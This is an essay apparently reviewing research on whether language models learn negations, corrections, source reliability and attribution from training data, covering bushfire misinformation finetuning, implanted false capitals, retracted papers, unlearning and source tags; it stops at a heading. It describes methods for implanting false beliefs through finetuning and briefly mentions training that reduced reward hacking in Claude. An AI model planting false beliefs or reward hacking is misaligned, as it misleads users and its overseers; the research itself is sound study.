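In January 2020, Facebook posts claimed that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 people for arson during the bushfires. The police had reported legal action, including cautions, against 183 people, but had charged only 24 of them over fires allegedly lit deliberately. Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, trained a small language model on these posts, on corrected versions of them, or on neutral text. The main text calls the model a Qwen3.5 model, but the appendix consistently specifies Qwen2.5-1.5B.

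Each condition had three training runs of 256,000 tokens, including 100 passages of the relevant kind. The false passages made up 1.76% of the tokens, about 4,500, compared with millions in SDF. All the runs also included accurate text that gave the figure of 183 with its real meaning, so the false posts were not the only source of the number.

The researchers then asked each model for 12 summaries, opinions and briefings about the fires. Separately, they asked how many people police had charged over deliberately lit fires, and compared the replies with thresholds of 50 and 100. The true figure is below both, so a reply above either threshold counted as a wrong decision.

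| Training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers with a wrong number of people charged | Wrong decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| False posts | 15 of 36 | 17 of 36 | 86 of 96 |
| Corrected posts | 3 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 48 of 96 |
| Neutral text | 1 of 36 | 2 of 36 | 68 of 96 |

Thirteen of the 15 false assertions came in reply to prompts that didn't mention arson. Only seven of them included the number 183, while others gave the number arrested as 133 or even 13. Early in training, 22 of 48 replies about the number charged gave 183, and by the end only 3 did. But many of the others now gave 133, which is still far too high, and wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86. The three runs produced 2, 5 and 8 false assertions out of 12, while no run in the other two conditions produced more than one.

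Training on corrected posts therefore did much better than training on false ones, at least for the arson story. This may not mean that the models retained a correction, because the corrected posts seem to state what the police reported rather than deny that anyone had been arrested for arson. Tian and Rizoiu wrote them as paired versions of the false posts, with the same date and reporting period, and left out the one post in their source that rebutted the claim. A briefing from one of the models trained on the corrected posts, for example, reported that police had charged 14 people over bushfires that were allegedly lit deliberately.

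If so, dropping a "not" from the text would not have left a false claim, and the result can't test whether models lose negation. It is evidence against the cruder idea that any text linking arson to the bushfires will lead a model to produce the arson story. The models evidently learned more than a loose association between the two topics.

A second experiment shows how closely the learned claim followed the wording. The researchers wrote new passages that varied the number and the legal description separately, and they again did three runs for each combination. With four prompts per run, each row covers 12 answers.

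| Passages in the training text | Answers asserting arrests for arson | Answers giving 183 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 people, alleged charges | 0% | 0% |
| 24 people, arson arrests | 58.3% | 0% |
| 183 people, alleged charges | 0% | 41.7% |
| 183 people, arson arrests | 66.7% | 41.7% |
| Neutral text | 0% | 0% |

The number and the legal description had separate effects. A correct number did not prevent the arson story, and an inflated number did not cause it. The pattern was the same but weaker on the 12 earlier prompts.

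The accurate wording itself contains an operator, "alleged", which leaves open whether anyone lit the fires on purpose. Models trained on this wording used "alleged" in at least half of their answers, describing people as charged over alleged deliberately lit fires. They may have repeated the word as part of a stock phrase, without it affecting how they treat the accusation. Only 1 of 12 answers from models trained on the fully accurate passages got everything right, including the number, the period and the fact that the charges were unproven.

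Labelling plausible falsehoods barely helped in Slocum and colleagues' experiment, whereas replacing the false statement with a true one mostly prevented models from learning the arson story. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes finetuning on text that is 5 to 10% falsehoods, each with both an explicit label and a correction. Judging by the results above, most of the benefit would probably come from the correction.

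### Teaching the truth after the falsehood

A correction often comes after a model has already learned the false claim. Tian and Rizoiu studied this by training models on statements about capital cities, such as "The capital of France is Berlin", then testing them with direct questions and in a game.

The game has a board of eight cities, which the model doesn't see. The model answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether the country's capital is among four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the city that best fits the answers. Each city has its own pattern of correct answers, and any two patterns differ on four of the seven questions, so one wrong answer can't change the result. For the rule to pick the false capital over the true one, the model usually has to give the answer that fits the false capital on at least three of the four questions that separate them.

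After training on 1,000 false statements per country, eight models chose the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of direct comparisons. In the game, they chose it only 2.7 to 21.3% of the time, which was 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than matching models trained on true statements. For the smallest model, most of the drop between the two tests already appeared on single questions separating the two capitals, where it favoured the false one 42.4% of the time. If its answers were independent, it would favour the false capital on at least three of four such questions about 21% of the time, almost exactly the rate at which the false capital won the game.

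The training text may also be partly responsible, since it used just five sentence templates. Slocum and colleagues found that training on less varied documents had little effect on direct answers but made models much less likely to apply a claim to related tasks. In another test, models trained on false capitals usually gave the right currency for a country when asked for the currency alone. When asked to name the capital first, they gave the false capital and then the currency used there on 63 of 231 questions, such as Berlin and the euro for Chile. They made this currency error on one question when they answered directly.

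The researchers then tried to repair the damage in Qwen2.5-1.5B. More training on unrelated text didn't remove the false capitals, and in one set of runs the number of answers that began with a false capital rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on the true statements restored the direct answers, but whether it also restored the game depended on the design.

In one design, the false statements had replaced the true ones. After 2,048 updates on the true statements, the models preferred the right capital in 96.4 to 100% of direct comparisons but picked it in only 10.8% of games, where guessing would give 12.5%. Models that received the same updates without earlier training on false statements picked it in 88.4% of games.

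The combination of false training and correction seems to have damaged the models' ability to answer this kind of question at all. Before the correction, the models had been right in 81 to 94% of games. Afterwards, they answered "true" about half the time whether or not that was correct. They did badly even when both capitals were in the same group of four, where either belief leads to the same answer (39.1% right, against 86.1% for the corrected models without false training). The errors don't support the idea that the false belief survived the correction, since only 25 of 825 games ended with the false capital. Additional training alone doesn't explain the damage, because an equal amount of unrelated text did much less harm. The mechanism is unknown, and the finding rests on three runs of one small model.

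In the other design, the researchers had added the false statements and kept the true ones. Correction then brought accuracy on direct questions to 98.8%, but accuracy in the game fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. The corrected models did better in the game than models with no false training in some runs and worse in others, so it is unclear whether the false training did lasting harm to performance there. It did leave some trace, because the corrected models preferred the true capital by a smaller margin and, when told to use the false one, did so on 125 of 165 boards, compared with 72 for the models that had never learned it.

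As in the bushfire study, these corrections were true assertions. No training sentence said that Berlin is *not* the capital of France, so the experiments show how one claim replaces another but do not test negation. They still matter for measuring the effect of a denial, because testing a model with a direct question can overstate both how deeply it has learned a claim and how fully a correction has undone it.

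### Corrections that never reached the training data

Outside the laboratory, a model may repeat a corrected error because its training data didn't include the correction, in which case the model had no operator to lose. Gracia (2026), in *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data*, measured how often this happens with official corrections. The European Union, for example, publishes the correct wording of a faulty passage in a separate notice and leaves the original publication unchanged. Of 2,082 such errors that Gracia could check in a public dataset of legal texts, 1,989 (95.5%) were still uncorrected. Some are serious. For example, the published French version of one directive requires employers to keep certain records for at least one year, but the correction changes this to two.

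Scientific text has a similar problem. Gracia estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers for training language models, contains about 12,200 papers that journals have retracted. In a sample of these papers, 79% had no mention of their retraction anywhere in the collection. The exact figures are somewhat uncertain because an AI model did nearly all the reading and classification in this study, and a law student checked only a few of the legal examples.

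Gracia also asked five models 59 questions whose answers depend on a corrected passage in EU law. More than half of the answers matched neither the erroneous nor the corrected version. Of the 127 that matched one, 57 (45%) gave the erroneous version, about what guessing would produce. In a separate comparison, a legal language model trained on this kind of data was no more likely to prefer the erroneous passages than the general model it came from. The study therefore doesn't show that the wrong answers came from the uncorrected data.

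The models chose the corrected version of a passage 53.4% of the time when they were shown both versions without labels. The four larger models mostly picked whichever came second. When each version had its date and a label identifying it as the original or the correction, those four chose the corrected version 99 to 100% of the time, and the fifth, Mistral 7B, chose it 65% of the time. This test was easy because the prompt practically gave the answer away, but it shows that the larger models can follow a correction they are reading. Gracia rightly notes that it does not show what the same label would do in training data, and the disclaimers in Slocum and colleagues' documents are a reason to doubt that the label would work there.

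Famous retractions are a harder case, since the training data probably included news of them. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, Thelwall (2026) used 161 retracted articles that had received a lot of attention on social media. All had been retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. Given the title and abstract, three open models answered in 82 to 88% of cases that the article had not been retracted.

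The models had still learned something about the retractions. They flagged 12 to 18% of the retracted articles, compared with about 0.1% of unretracted ones. All three models flagged the same 14 articles, whereas fewer than one would be expected by chance. But the detailed reasons they gave for retractions were usually wrong.

This looks more like a lost operator, but there are at least two other explanations. The articles and enthusiastic reports about them may have appeared far more often in the training data than news of their retraction. The models also had to answer from the title and abstract, and they often replied that the text gave no sign of a retraction, so those answers may reflect a search of the prompt rather than recall. The test also covered an article's status, not its findings. A model could forget that a journal had retracted a paper and still have learned from later work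 that its conclusion was wrong.

When a paper is retracted after the training data was collected, developers might try to remove its claim from the model. Paul, Patwardhan and Cohan (2026), in *Can Scientific Claims Be Removed from Large Language Models?*, tested this on 141 claims from papers retracted after 2024, all of them in the Dolma training corpus. They wrote two sets of questions about the same claims, trained the model to stop giving the answers to one set, and checked whether it still gave the answers to the other. With one common method, exact answers from OLMo-3-7B fell from 88% to 45% on the first set but only from 85% to 78% on the second. The model had mostly unlearned how to answer particular questions and still retained the claim. A different method reduced exact answers in a Llama model to 33% and 13% on the two sets, but it also lowered the model's score on a test of general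 knowledge from 65% to 51%.

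## Does training teach a model who made a claim and how far to trust it?

If models learned to give less weight to sources that are often wrong, developers would have less need to remove false claims one at a time. Someone who reads "The ministry says that the bridge is unsafe" can remember who made the claim, and can also use the ministry's record to decide how far to trust it. A model could learn either skill without the other.

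### A tag that marks reliable definitions

Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, tested whether a model can learn how far to trust a source. They used Pythia, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, and a set of questions about 4,000 famous people. They gave most of these people a random string as an alias. A definition was a line such as "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag that represents the source and "xyz" is the alias for Cleopatra. Because the tags were random, the model couldn't have learned anything about them in pretraining.

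In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of aliases and, in separate texts, on questions and answers about those aliases. Each definition carried one of two tags. For the 1,000 people whose definitions carried the reliable tag, the answers matched the definition, so if xyz was defined as a queen's alias, the answers described a queen. Definitions with the other tag were always wrong. One might give abc as an alias for Socrates, while the answers about abc described someone else. In the second stage, the model was trained only on definitions, covering 320 new aliases for each tag, and all of these definitions were true.

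When the researchers asked about the new aliases, the model did better on those with the reliable tag. They describe the differences as "small but significant", based on 20 runs with new random strings each time. The gap was larger when they asked directly for the name behind an alias. The second stage contained no questions, so treating the tags differently did not lower the training loss. The model had learned to do this in the first stage. The researchers call this implicit meta-learning, because ordinary training had changed how the model learned from later text.

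The model predicted the text of both kinds of definition equally well during training. It had apparently memorised them to the same degree, and the tag affected how much it used them to answer questions.

The model relied on the tags more when they were better at marking which definitions were true. When the tags were unrelated to truth, they had no effect. When they were right 95% of the time, the model relied more on the few false definitions with the tag usually attached to true ones than on the few true definitions with the other tag, even though the training answers about those aliases contradicted the false definitions and supported the true ones.

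The model never completely distrusted the unreliable tag, however. After the first stage, it did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition at all. It had absorbed some of the content of definitions with the unreliable tag, although this could only hurt its performance on the training questions. Oddly, when asked for names directly, the model did better on definitions with a third tag, which first appeared in the second stage, than on those with the reliable tag. The researchers can't explain this result, which disappeared when they combined the two stages.

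### How a tag can change what training does

The training loss has no term for trust, so it isn't obvious how a tag could affect learning at all. One explanation concerns gradients, the directions in which training adjusts the weights. When the model takes a small step to learn a definition, its loss on a related question changes by roughly

change in L_question ≈ −η (∇L_question · ∇L_definition)

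where η is the step size. If the two gradients point in similar directions, learning the definition also improves the answer. If they are at right angles, the model learns the definition as a string of words and its answers stay the same.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues found that after the first stage, before the model had seen any of the new definitions, the gradients of definitions with the reliable tag were better aligned with those of the matching questions than the gradients of definitions with the other tag were. So the first stage seems to have made the model learn more from definitions with the reliable tag. The cause of the alignment is less clear. Training in larger batches weakened the effect, as one theory of gradient alignment predicts, but it also lowered performance generally.

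The model might instead store both kinds of definition and learn to retrieve only the reliable ones, perhaps by looking up an alias's tag when answering a question about it. But in the standard setup, a probe on the model's internal vectors failed to detect which tag an alias had come with, or even whether the alias had been defined. This is weak evidence that a model can learn more from a good source without recording which source it was.

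The effect on direct questions also depended on word order, appearing only when the name came last in the definition. If the tag comes after "Cleopatra", the model has already had to predict "Cleopatra" without it. The same would apply to "The bridge is unsafe, according to the ministry", where the source comes after the claim.

A side experiment replaced the random tags with "is" and "is not" and skipped the first stage, so the model had to rely on its ordinary understanding of those words. When asked directly who an alias was, the model showed more learning from the "is" statements than from the "is not" statements. On questions about attributes, such as the country where the person had lived, "is" had no advantage. This could mean that the model took the negation into account only in its most direct answers, or that it had learned too little from either kind of statement to answer questions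 about attributes.

### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) used more realistic sources. They trained GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots from two invented outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about what each chatbot did. For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no source. Each of these agreed with one of the outlets, so together they showed which outlet was usually right. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did.

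| How often TechNews was right in training | How often the model's answer matched TechNews |
|---|---|
| 100% | 98% |
| 90% | 100% |
| 75% | 92% |
| 50% | 60% |

The effect is much larger than in the tag experiment, though the two tests aren't comparable. In this test the model had to choose between two competing descriptions, so even a slight preference could decide nearly every answer. The expected result in the last row is about 50%, so the 60% there may reflect chance or a bias toward the name.

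In the third row, the model chose TechNews's claim 92% of the time, compared with the 75% expected if it had merely copied the proportions in its training data. That is sensible if it has to pick one claim, but a forced choice can't show whether the model assigned less confidence to TechNews's claims when the outlet was right 75% of the time than when it was always right. The experiment also tested only whether the model could state what a chatbot does. When Berglund and colleagues tested whether models would act on the more reliable source's description, the early results were inconclusive.

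Li, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Formality is Favored*, found a similar effect with wording closer to ordinary attribution. They trained LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of invented people, each beginning with "According to" and the name of an invented newspaper. The newspapers formed two groups, which contradicted each other. For some people, further biographies that named no source supported one version or the other. For people with only the two conflicting versions, the researchers counted how often the model gave the first group's version the higher probability.

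When the unsourced biographies supported both groups equally, the model chose each group's claims about half the time. The more those biographies favored one group, the more the model preferred that group's claims about other people. The preference also appeared when every citation named the same invented newspaper and only the volume number, below or above 1,000, showed which ones to trust, so the model wasn't just learning a list of reliable names. The preference developed gradually and levelled off after about ten passes through the data.

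### Credible institutions that made no difference

Slocum and colleagues looked for the same kind of trust in synthetic document finetuning and found almost none. One version of their documents attributed the false claims to well-known, credible people and institutions, another attributed them to believable invented ones, and a third removed all affiliations and signs of credibility. None of these changes affected how much the models believed the claims.

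The fourth version replaced technical language with everyday language, and this did lower belief on some tests. The drop was largest on a test that gave the model highly technical text. But the rewriting also made many documents more generic, so the researchers couldn't tell exactly what caused the drop.

### Do these results conflict?

These findings may not conflict, because the experiments tested different things. In the studies that found an effect, sources contradicted each other or had been wrong before, and the training data showed which to believe. Slocum and colleagues' documents all supported the same claim, whatever their source. Nothing in them showed that a document from a famous university was more likely to be right than one with no affiliation. Li and colleagues' newspapers also had no effect when the rest of the data supported both groups equally.

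Slocum and colleagues also compared credible sources only with neutral ones. They found that a prestigious name added nothing, but a model might still believe a notorious hoaxer less readily. The amount of training may matter as well, since a small advantage for credible sources could have disappeared after tens of thousands of documents that all asserted the same thing.

Even if a source matters only when training has shown that it predicts something, pretraining should already have shown this for real institutions. Models do rank sources sensibly when they read. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open models pairs of tables that disagreed about an invented person, place or product, and measured how much naming the sources changed the models' answers. Eleven preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. One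 of the 13 was Llama 3.1 70B, from the same family as the model that Slocum and colleagues trained. Models of this kind evidently know something about credibility, but that knowledge seems not to have affected what they learned from the documents.

One possible reason is that a prestigious name is a poor guide to whether a text is true. Harvard appears in news reports, novels, adverts and hoaxes, so its name may do little to help a model predict whether a document's claims fit the rest of its training data. A tag that appears only on true definitions is far more informative. Repetition could also contribute. Schuster and colleagues found that repeating a claim from a less credible source in the prompt was enough to reverse the models' preferences. Training on thousands of documents that make the same claim repeats it far more often, although this may not work in the same way.

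How far a model trusts a text might depend more on the text's style than on the names in it. When Li and colleagues trained a model on conflicting biographies written in different styles, it favored some styles over others, even with no other evidence about which biography was right.

| Styles in conflict | Share of statements for which the first style's version won |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
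| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Correct and poor spelling | 59.5% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Social media and novel | 50.2% |

The model also learned faster from newspaper and scientific styles when nothing contradicted them, which fits the drop Slocum and colleagues saw with everyday language. These preferences are modest. The preference for newspapers disappeared when Li and colleagues added biographies that supported the newspaper and novel versions equally often, and it reversed when nine in ten of the added biographies supported the novels. They infer that models come to favor formal text in pretraining because it tends to agree with other text, but they couldn't test this directly because they only finetuned existing models.

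A fairer test of named sources would have them contradict each other. One copy of a model could train on text in which the ministry says that the bridge is unsafe and a notorious hoax site says, equally often, that it is safe. A second copy would train on the same text with the sources swapped. If both copies gave the same answer about the bridge, the names would have made no difference.

### Fiction and quotation

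A novel is an extreme case of a text whose claims nobody asserts. The biographies in novel style opened with phrases like "Once upon a time", so a reader might ignore any date of birth that followed. The model still preferred the novel's version to the newspaper's for more than a third of the statements. It also treated novels no worse than social media posts, which people do write to inform each other. So it seems to have responded to how informal the text was, and not to whether it was fiction.

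Explicit labels may work better, but the evidence is weak. In an informal experiment posted on a forum, a model believed a false text less when it was attributed to a known fiction author, or when a credible expert called it false, than when it was simply stated to be false. The experiment appears to have tested only one claim, and the person who ran it later agreed that the result was largely due to differences in phrasing, or to the model learning to disbelieve that particular claim. The result is therefore little more than a reason to run a proper experiment. Slocum and colleagues found that labelling plausible claims as coming from "Makebelievistan" made little difference, but a made-up country is a much less familiar sign of fiction than a novelist's name.

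Weak evidence suggests that models may represent some implanted claims a little like suppositions, even when the documents state them as fact. In Slocum and colleagues' probe for implanted falsehoods, one kind of feature that counted against a statement's truth responds to hypothetical scenarios. This might reflect slight doubt about the claims, or just the way generated documents read.

The closest evidence on reported speech comes from the "According to" openings. A strict reader of two newspapers that disagree would remember only what each had reported, and would believe neither until they had some reason to trust one. The preference score can't show whether a model does the same, because it measures only which version has the higher probability under the model. A model that gave one birthplace nearly all the probability would get the same score as a model that gave it only slightly more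 than the other.

### Web addresses in pretraining

A simple way to teach a model about sources is to put the web address in front of each page of pretraining text. In *Physics of Language Models* (2024), mixing random junk into the training data greatly reduced how much useful knowledge a model stored. Adding a special token to the useful text, much like the name "wikipedia.org", recovered part of the loss, even though nobody told the model what the token meant. With the token, the model stored as much after 300 exposures to each fact as it would have after 100 without the junk. But "useful" meant text whose facts came up often, so the model learned where facts recur, not which sources are accurate.

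Addresses also help with real web text. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on pages with their addresses needed 60 billion tokens to match one trained on 100 billion without them. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) suggests that the model may learn to favor good sites, or that the addresses may simply help it group similar pages. Topic labels written by another model worked about as well as addresses in that study, which supports the grouping explanation. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* found no benefit from topics or quality scores, possibly because its labels were too coarse. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), coarse labels did little, but sufficiently fine-grained ones, including quality scores, could speed up training much as addresses do. The gain therefore doesn't depend on knowing who wrote the page, and none of these comparisons measured whether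 the models believed false claims less when they came from poor sites.

### Learning to name the source

Attribution also requires remembering where a fact came from, which source-aware training tries to teach. Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024), in *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, generated 100,000 short documents containing facts about invented people, each with an identifier. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on the documents, then finetuned it on half of them to answer questions and name the supporting document. The test questions were about the other half, so the model had to recall identifiers it had not been finetuned to cite.

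Whether the model could name its source depended on where the identifier appeared in the document. With one identifier at the start or end, the model answered questions but could hardly ever name the right source. Khalifa and colleagues think it had linked the identifier to the whole document rather than to the individual facts. With the identifier repeated after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the questions correctly, and for 47.3% of those it also named the right document as its first choice. It could choose only among existing identifiers, but with 100,000 documents a guess would almost never be right.

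A single identifier at the end of the document also worked if, after answering, the model recited the rest of the document before giving the source. So the link between fact and source was in the weights, but the model needed the surrounding text to retrieve it. A test that asked only for the source would have missed this link.

When the researchers placed the same fact in several different documents, the model got better at answering but no better at citing. Citations improved only when the model saw the same document several times with its sentences in a different order. This is consistent with the idea that each new context strengthens the fact, but only repeated pairing ties it to its source. In ordinary training data, a popular claim appears in many places under many names, which helps a model learn the claim but makes it harder to remember who made it.

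Attribution is harder to learn from real documents. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) trained models on Wikipedia, web pages, scientific papers and newly written documents, using titles as identifiers. Adding the title at the end of each document let models cite passages they had memorised word for word, but they rarely connected a paraphrased fact with its source. Placing the title closer to each fact helped only slightly. Generating extra training text worked better. This text included questions about the contents of a named document, and answers that ended by naming the document they came from. In two Qwen models, it raised the share of correct citations by up to 30.2 percentage points compared with adding titles alone.

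A model trained this way might well be able to name the ministry as the source of the claim about the bridge, but it could still call the bridge unsafe with full confidence. Both studies count a citation as support for the model's own answer, so the training rewards the model for repeating what a source says and naming the source, and never for leaving open whether the source is right.

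## Why might an operator be harder to learn than the content it governs?

One possible reason an operator might leave a weaker trace in the weights than its content is that ordinary next-token training gives a model little practice at leaving a claim open, and training it to cite its sources gives it none. Combining an operator with its content may also be computationally hard, operators may rarely matter in ordinary text, or models may store an operator separately from its content, so that it can be lost.

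During pretraining, a model learns what "not" does in general. When it later trains on a new article, it also has to learn that the article denied one particular claim. It could fail to learn this even if it handles "not" perfectly in its prompts.

### Practice at predicting the denied words

When a model trains on "The minister denied that the bridge is unsafe", it practices predicting "unsafe". The arithmetic of the output layer shows how this can spill over into contexts that contain no denial. Let h be the model's final vector just before "unsafe", and let w be the row of the unembedding matrix that belongs to that word. The word's logit is

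z = w · h

If the model gives "unsafe" the probability P, a gradient step of size η changes the row by

Δw = η (1 − P) h

In another context, where the final vector is h′, the same step changes the logit of "unsafe" by

Δz′ = Δw · h′ = η (1 − P) (h · h′)

Dividing this by the change in the original context gives the spill-over, (h · h′) / |h|².

Suppose the final vector is c in a neutral context such as "The bridge is" and c + n in the minister's sentence, where n is the effect of the denial. Let c and n be perpendicular, with lengths 3 and 1. Then |c + n|² = 9 + 1 = 10, while (c + n) · c = 9. A step that raises the logit of "unsafe" by 1 after the denial therefore raises it by 9/10 in the neutral context.

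The lengths in this illustration are made up, and a real training step also changes all the layers below. But it shows that the spill-over depends on how much the operator has changed the vector, relative to the rest of the sentence, when the model predicts the content. If the denial changed the vector as much as everything else in the sentence did, the spill-over would be one half. If the operator came after the content, as in "The bridge is unsafe, or so the rumor goes", n would be zero when the model predicted "unsafe", and the whole increase would carry over. A disclaimer at the top of a long document may have almost no effect on the vector by the time the model reaches the claim, which might help explain why the disclaimers in Slocum and colleagues' documents had so little effect on plausible claims.

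The weights could have changed in a way that affected only the denial. Adding n to the row would raise the logit by 1 after the minister's "denied" and leave it unchanged after "The bridge is". But the gradient step is the smallest change to the row that gives the same increase after "denied", and adding n is a change about 3.2 times as long. Nothing in the minister's sentence penalises a higher logit for "unsafe" elsewhere. Training on other text, such as "The bridge is safe", lowers that logit in the neutral context, so a model that trains on both sentences has to use n. This may partly explain why training on corrected posts mostly kept Tian and Rizoiu's models from learning the arson story.

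The experiment with random tags also fits this account. Krasheninnikov and colleagues think their model partly absorbed even the unreliable definitions "likely simply because of association by proximity", which is much the same idea as the spill-over.

The argument's weak point is that it covers only the word "unsafe", while the belief rate measures answers. The answer to "Is the bridge unsafe?" is "yes" or "no", and the model gets no practice at predicting either from the minister's sentence. A higher logit for "unsafe" could also lead to more "yes" answers, but that depends on the lower layers, which the arithmetic leaves out. The argument also has trouble with the "never" documents about Claude, which mostly reduced reward hacking. Any spill-over from their wording was too weak to cancel what else the model learned from them.

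Earlier training can also change how much spills over. The product h · h′ is a simple case of the gradient alignment that Krasheninnikov and colleagues measured, and they found weaker alignment for the unreliable tag. Training can therefore reduce how much some kinds of text affect a model's answers, at least when the training data contain the right examples.

### Truth as an exclusive-or

Whether a sentence is true depends on both its content and its polarity. Let a be 1 if the sentence names things that belong together, such as Paris and France, and −1 if it doesn't. Let p be 1 if the sentence is affirmative and −1 if it is negated. The sentence is true when a × p = 1. This is an exclusive-or, a function whose output flips when exactly one of its inputs flips.

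A linear rule can't compute it. Such a rule gives each sentence a score,

score = αa + βp + k

and calls the sentence true if the score is positive. "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in Japan" are both true, so both need positive scores, and their scores add up to 2k. "Paris is in Japan" and "Paris is not in France" are both false, so neither may have a positive score, but their scores also add up to 2k. No value of k satisfies both conditions, whatever α and β are. The best a linear rule can do is to get three of the four sentences right.

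Transformers aren't limited to linear rules, but they seem to favor simple ones. By one measure, a rule is simpler if it has lower sensitivity, which is the share of cases in which flipping an input changes the answer, summed over all the inputs. Exclusive-or has a sensitivity of 2, the highest possible for two inputs. The rule "true if the things belong together" has a sensitivity of 1, and it gets every affirmative sentence right.

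*Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions* (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time. When both had fitted their training data almost perfectly, the transformers had learned less sensitive functions. Even transformers with random weights were more likely to represent such functions, so some of the bias exists before training.

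This bias can lead a transformer to the wrong rule. In *Trapped by simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) trained models on strings of bits with some bits randomly flipped, and tested them on clean strings. In one experiment, they chose a function whose answers a much less sensitive function could predict about as well on the corrupted strings. The transformers learned the less sensitive function. When the researchers added a loss term that rewarded sensitivity, the transformers could learn the right function, but only if the reward was about the right strength.

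In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) added easier features that compete with the right one. The right feature was a parity, which extends exclusive-or to more inputs and depends on whether the number of ones among certain bits is odd. It predicted every label, while each of the five simpler features matched the label only 60% of the time. With 8,000 training examples, transformers generally struggled to use the parity when it involved ten or more bits. Their results often got worse when they trained on an endless supply of new examples instead.

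These failures are much less relevant to negation than they seem, because the exclusive-or of content and polarity has only two inputs. In Paren's setup, half of a feature's bits determine the label, so a parity spread over ten bits combines five of them. The transformers had far less trouble with smaller parities. When the only competing feature was right 85% of the time, they learned to use the fully predictive feature in every case, given at least 80,000 examples and correspondingly long training. Peters and colleagues also found that parity was an exception to their result. Transformers learned a parity of four bits out of twenty from corrupted strings more often than LSTMs did, although many runs failed. The best rule for corrupted parity strings is the parity itself, so the model has no more accurate rule to learn instead.

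Much of the difficulty of learning parity is finding which bits matter. The word "not" is easy to find because it is nearly always the same word, but working out what it applies to is harder, as in "The ministry does not know that the bridge is unsafe". Composition could therefore still be a problem, but more because of sentence structure than because of the exclusive-or itself. Poulis and colleagues also saw a shift from association to truth across Llama's layers, as one would expect if the model completes the computation but needs several layers to do so.

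### When ignoring "not" costs little

A model could also neglect operators because they seldom change the right prediction. Affirmative sentences are far more common than negated ones, though negation isn't rare. *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026) cites counts that put negation in over 28% of sentences in books, 27% in conversations, over 13% in biomedical papers and about 9% in Wikipedia. If every sentence were a simple claim and 9% of them were negated, a model that judged a sentence true whenever the things it mentions belong together would be right 91% of the time.

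Many negations also make no difference to the task. *An Analysis of Negation in Natural Language Understanding Corpora* (Hossain, Chinnappa and Blanco, 2022) examined datasets that researchers use to train and test language models, and called a negation unimportant if removing it left the right answer unchanged. The "no" matters in "Where would a person live if they wanted no neighbors?", but when a question asks where a teacher doesn't tolerate noise during a test, the answer is a classroom with or without the negation.

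| Collection | Task | Sentences with a negation | Unimportant negations |
|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | Answer everyday questions | 14.5% | 45.1% |
| SST-2 | Judge whether a film review is positive | 16.0% | 63% |
| STS-B | Rate how similar two texts are | 7.1% | 95.6% |
| QQP | Spot questions that mean the same | 8.1% | 97.4% |
| QNLI | Decide whether a text answers a question | 8.7% | 97.7% |
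| WiC | Decide whether a word has the same meaning twice | 8.2% | 100% |
| WSC | Work out what a pronoun refers to | 26.2% | 100% |

The model RoBERTa, trained separately on each collection, did worse where the negation mattered. On CommonsenseQA, its F1 score (a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1) was 0.62 for questions with unimportant negations and 0.47 for those with important ones. The gap was wider on QNLI, 0.92 against 0.67, but the lower score comes from only about 20 examples.

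If shortcuts explain this, performance should have dropped most on collections where the model could nearly always ignore negation. To some extent it did. The largest drops were on STS-B (33% on one measure and 26% on another) and QNLI (27%), though both results rest on few examples. But performance fell by about as much on CommonsenseQA (24%) as on QQP (21%), although 45% of the negations were unimportant in CommonsenseQA and 97% in QQP. Hossain and colleagues therefore call that share only a weak indicator of the drop. These collections are also a poor substitute for pretraining text, where the task is to predict the next word. Ignoring "not" may work even better there, because people often deny what others might have believed. For example, "France" may be quite a good guess after "The city of Paris is not in".

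Zhou and colleagues looked for the origin of the shortcut in pretraining. They tested versions of OLMo 2 saved at different stages on their pairs of affirmative and negated prompts. Accuracy on the negated prompts fell sharply early in training, then rose again and levelled off. Random guessing would be right about half the time, so the early fall suggests that OLMo 2 first learned that "amphibian" goes with "frog" and applied this with or without a preceding "not". Even early on, though, adding "not" usually moved the model's preference in the right direction.

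The curve fits the frequency explanation, because a model should learn an association that holds in most sentences before it learns the exceptions. It fits the simplicity bias equally well, because that also predicts that the model learns the less sensitive rule first. The end of the curve, where accuracy on the negated prompts stopped rising, is harder to explain by a shortage of examples, since OLMo 2 was presumably still training on negated sentences until the end of pretraining. Perhaps there were too few sentences where ignoring the "not" would have led to a bad prediction.

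Adding more negated sentences helps only modestly, and the type of negation matters. Tan and Blanco gave models further training in which they read a sentence and predicted whether the next one would contain a negation, with the same amount of training for each type. BERT-large's accuracy on questions about passages with negations rose from 46.8% to 50.1% after training on negations formed with affixes, such as "unable", but only to 48.3% after training on single words such as "not". BERT had already seen "not" very often in pretraining, so more examples of it may have helped less, and the result doesn't count strongly against the frequency explanation.

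### A tag that comes loose

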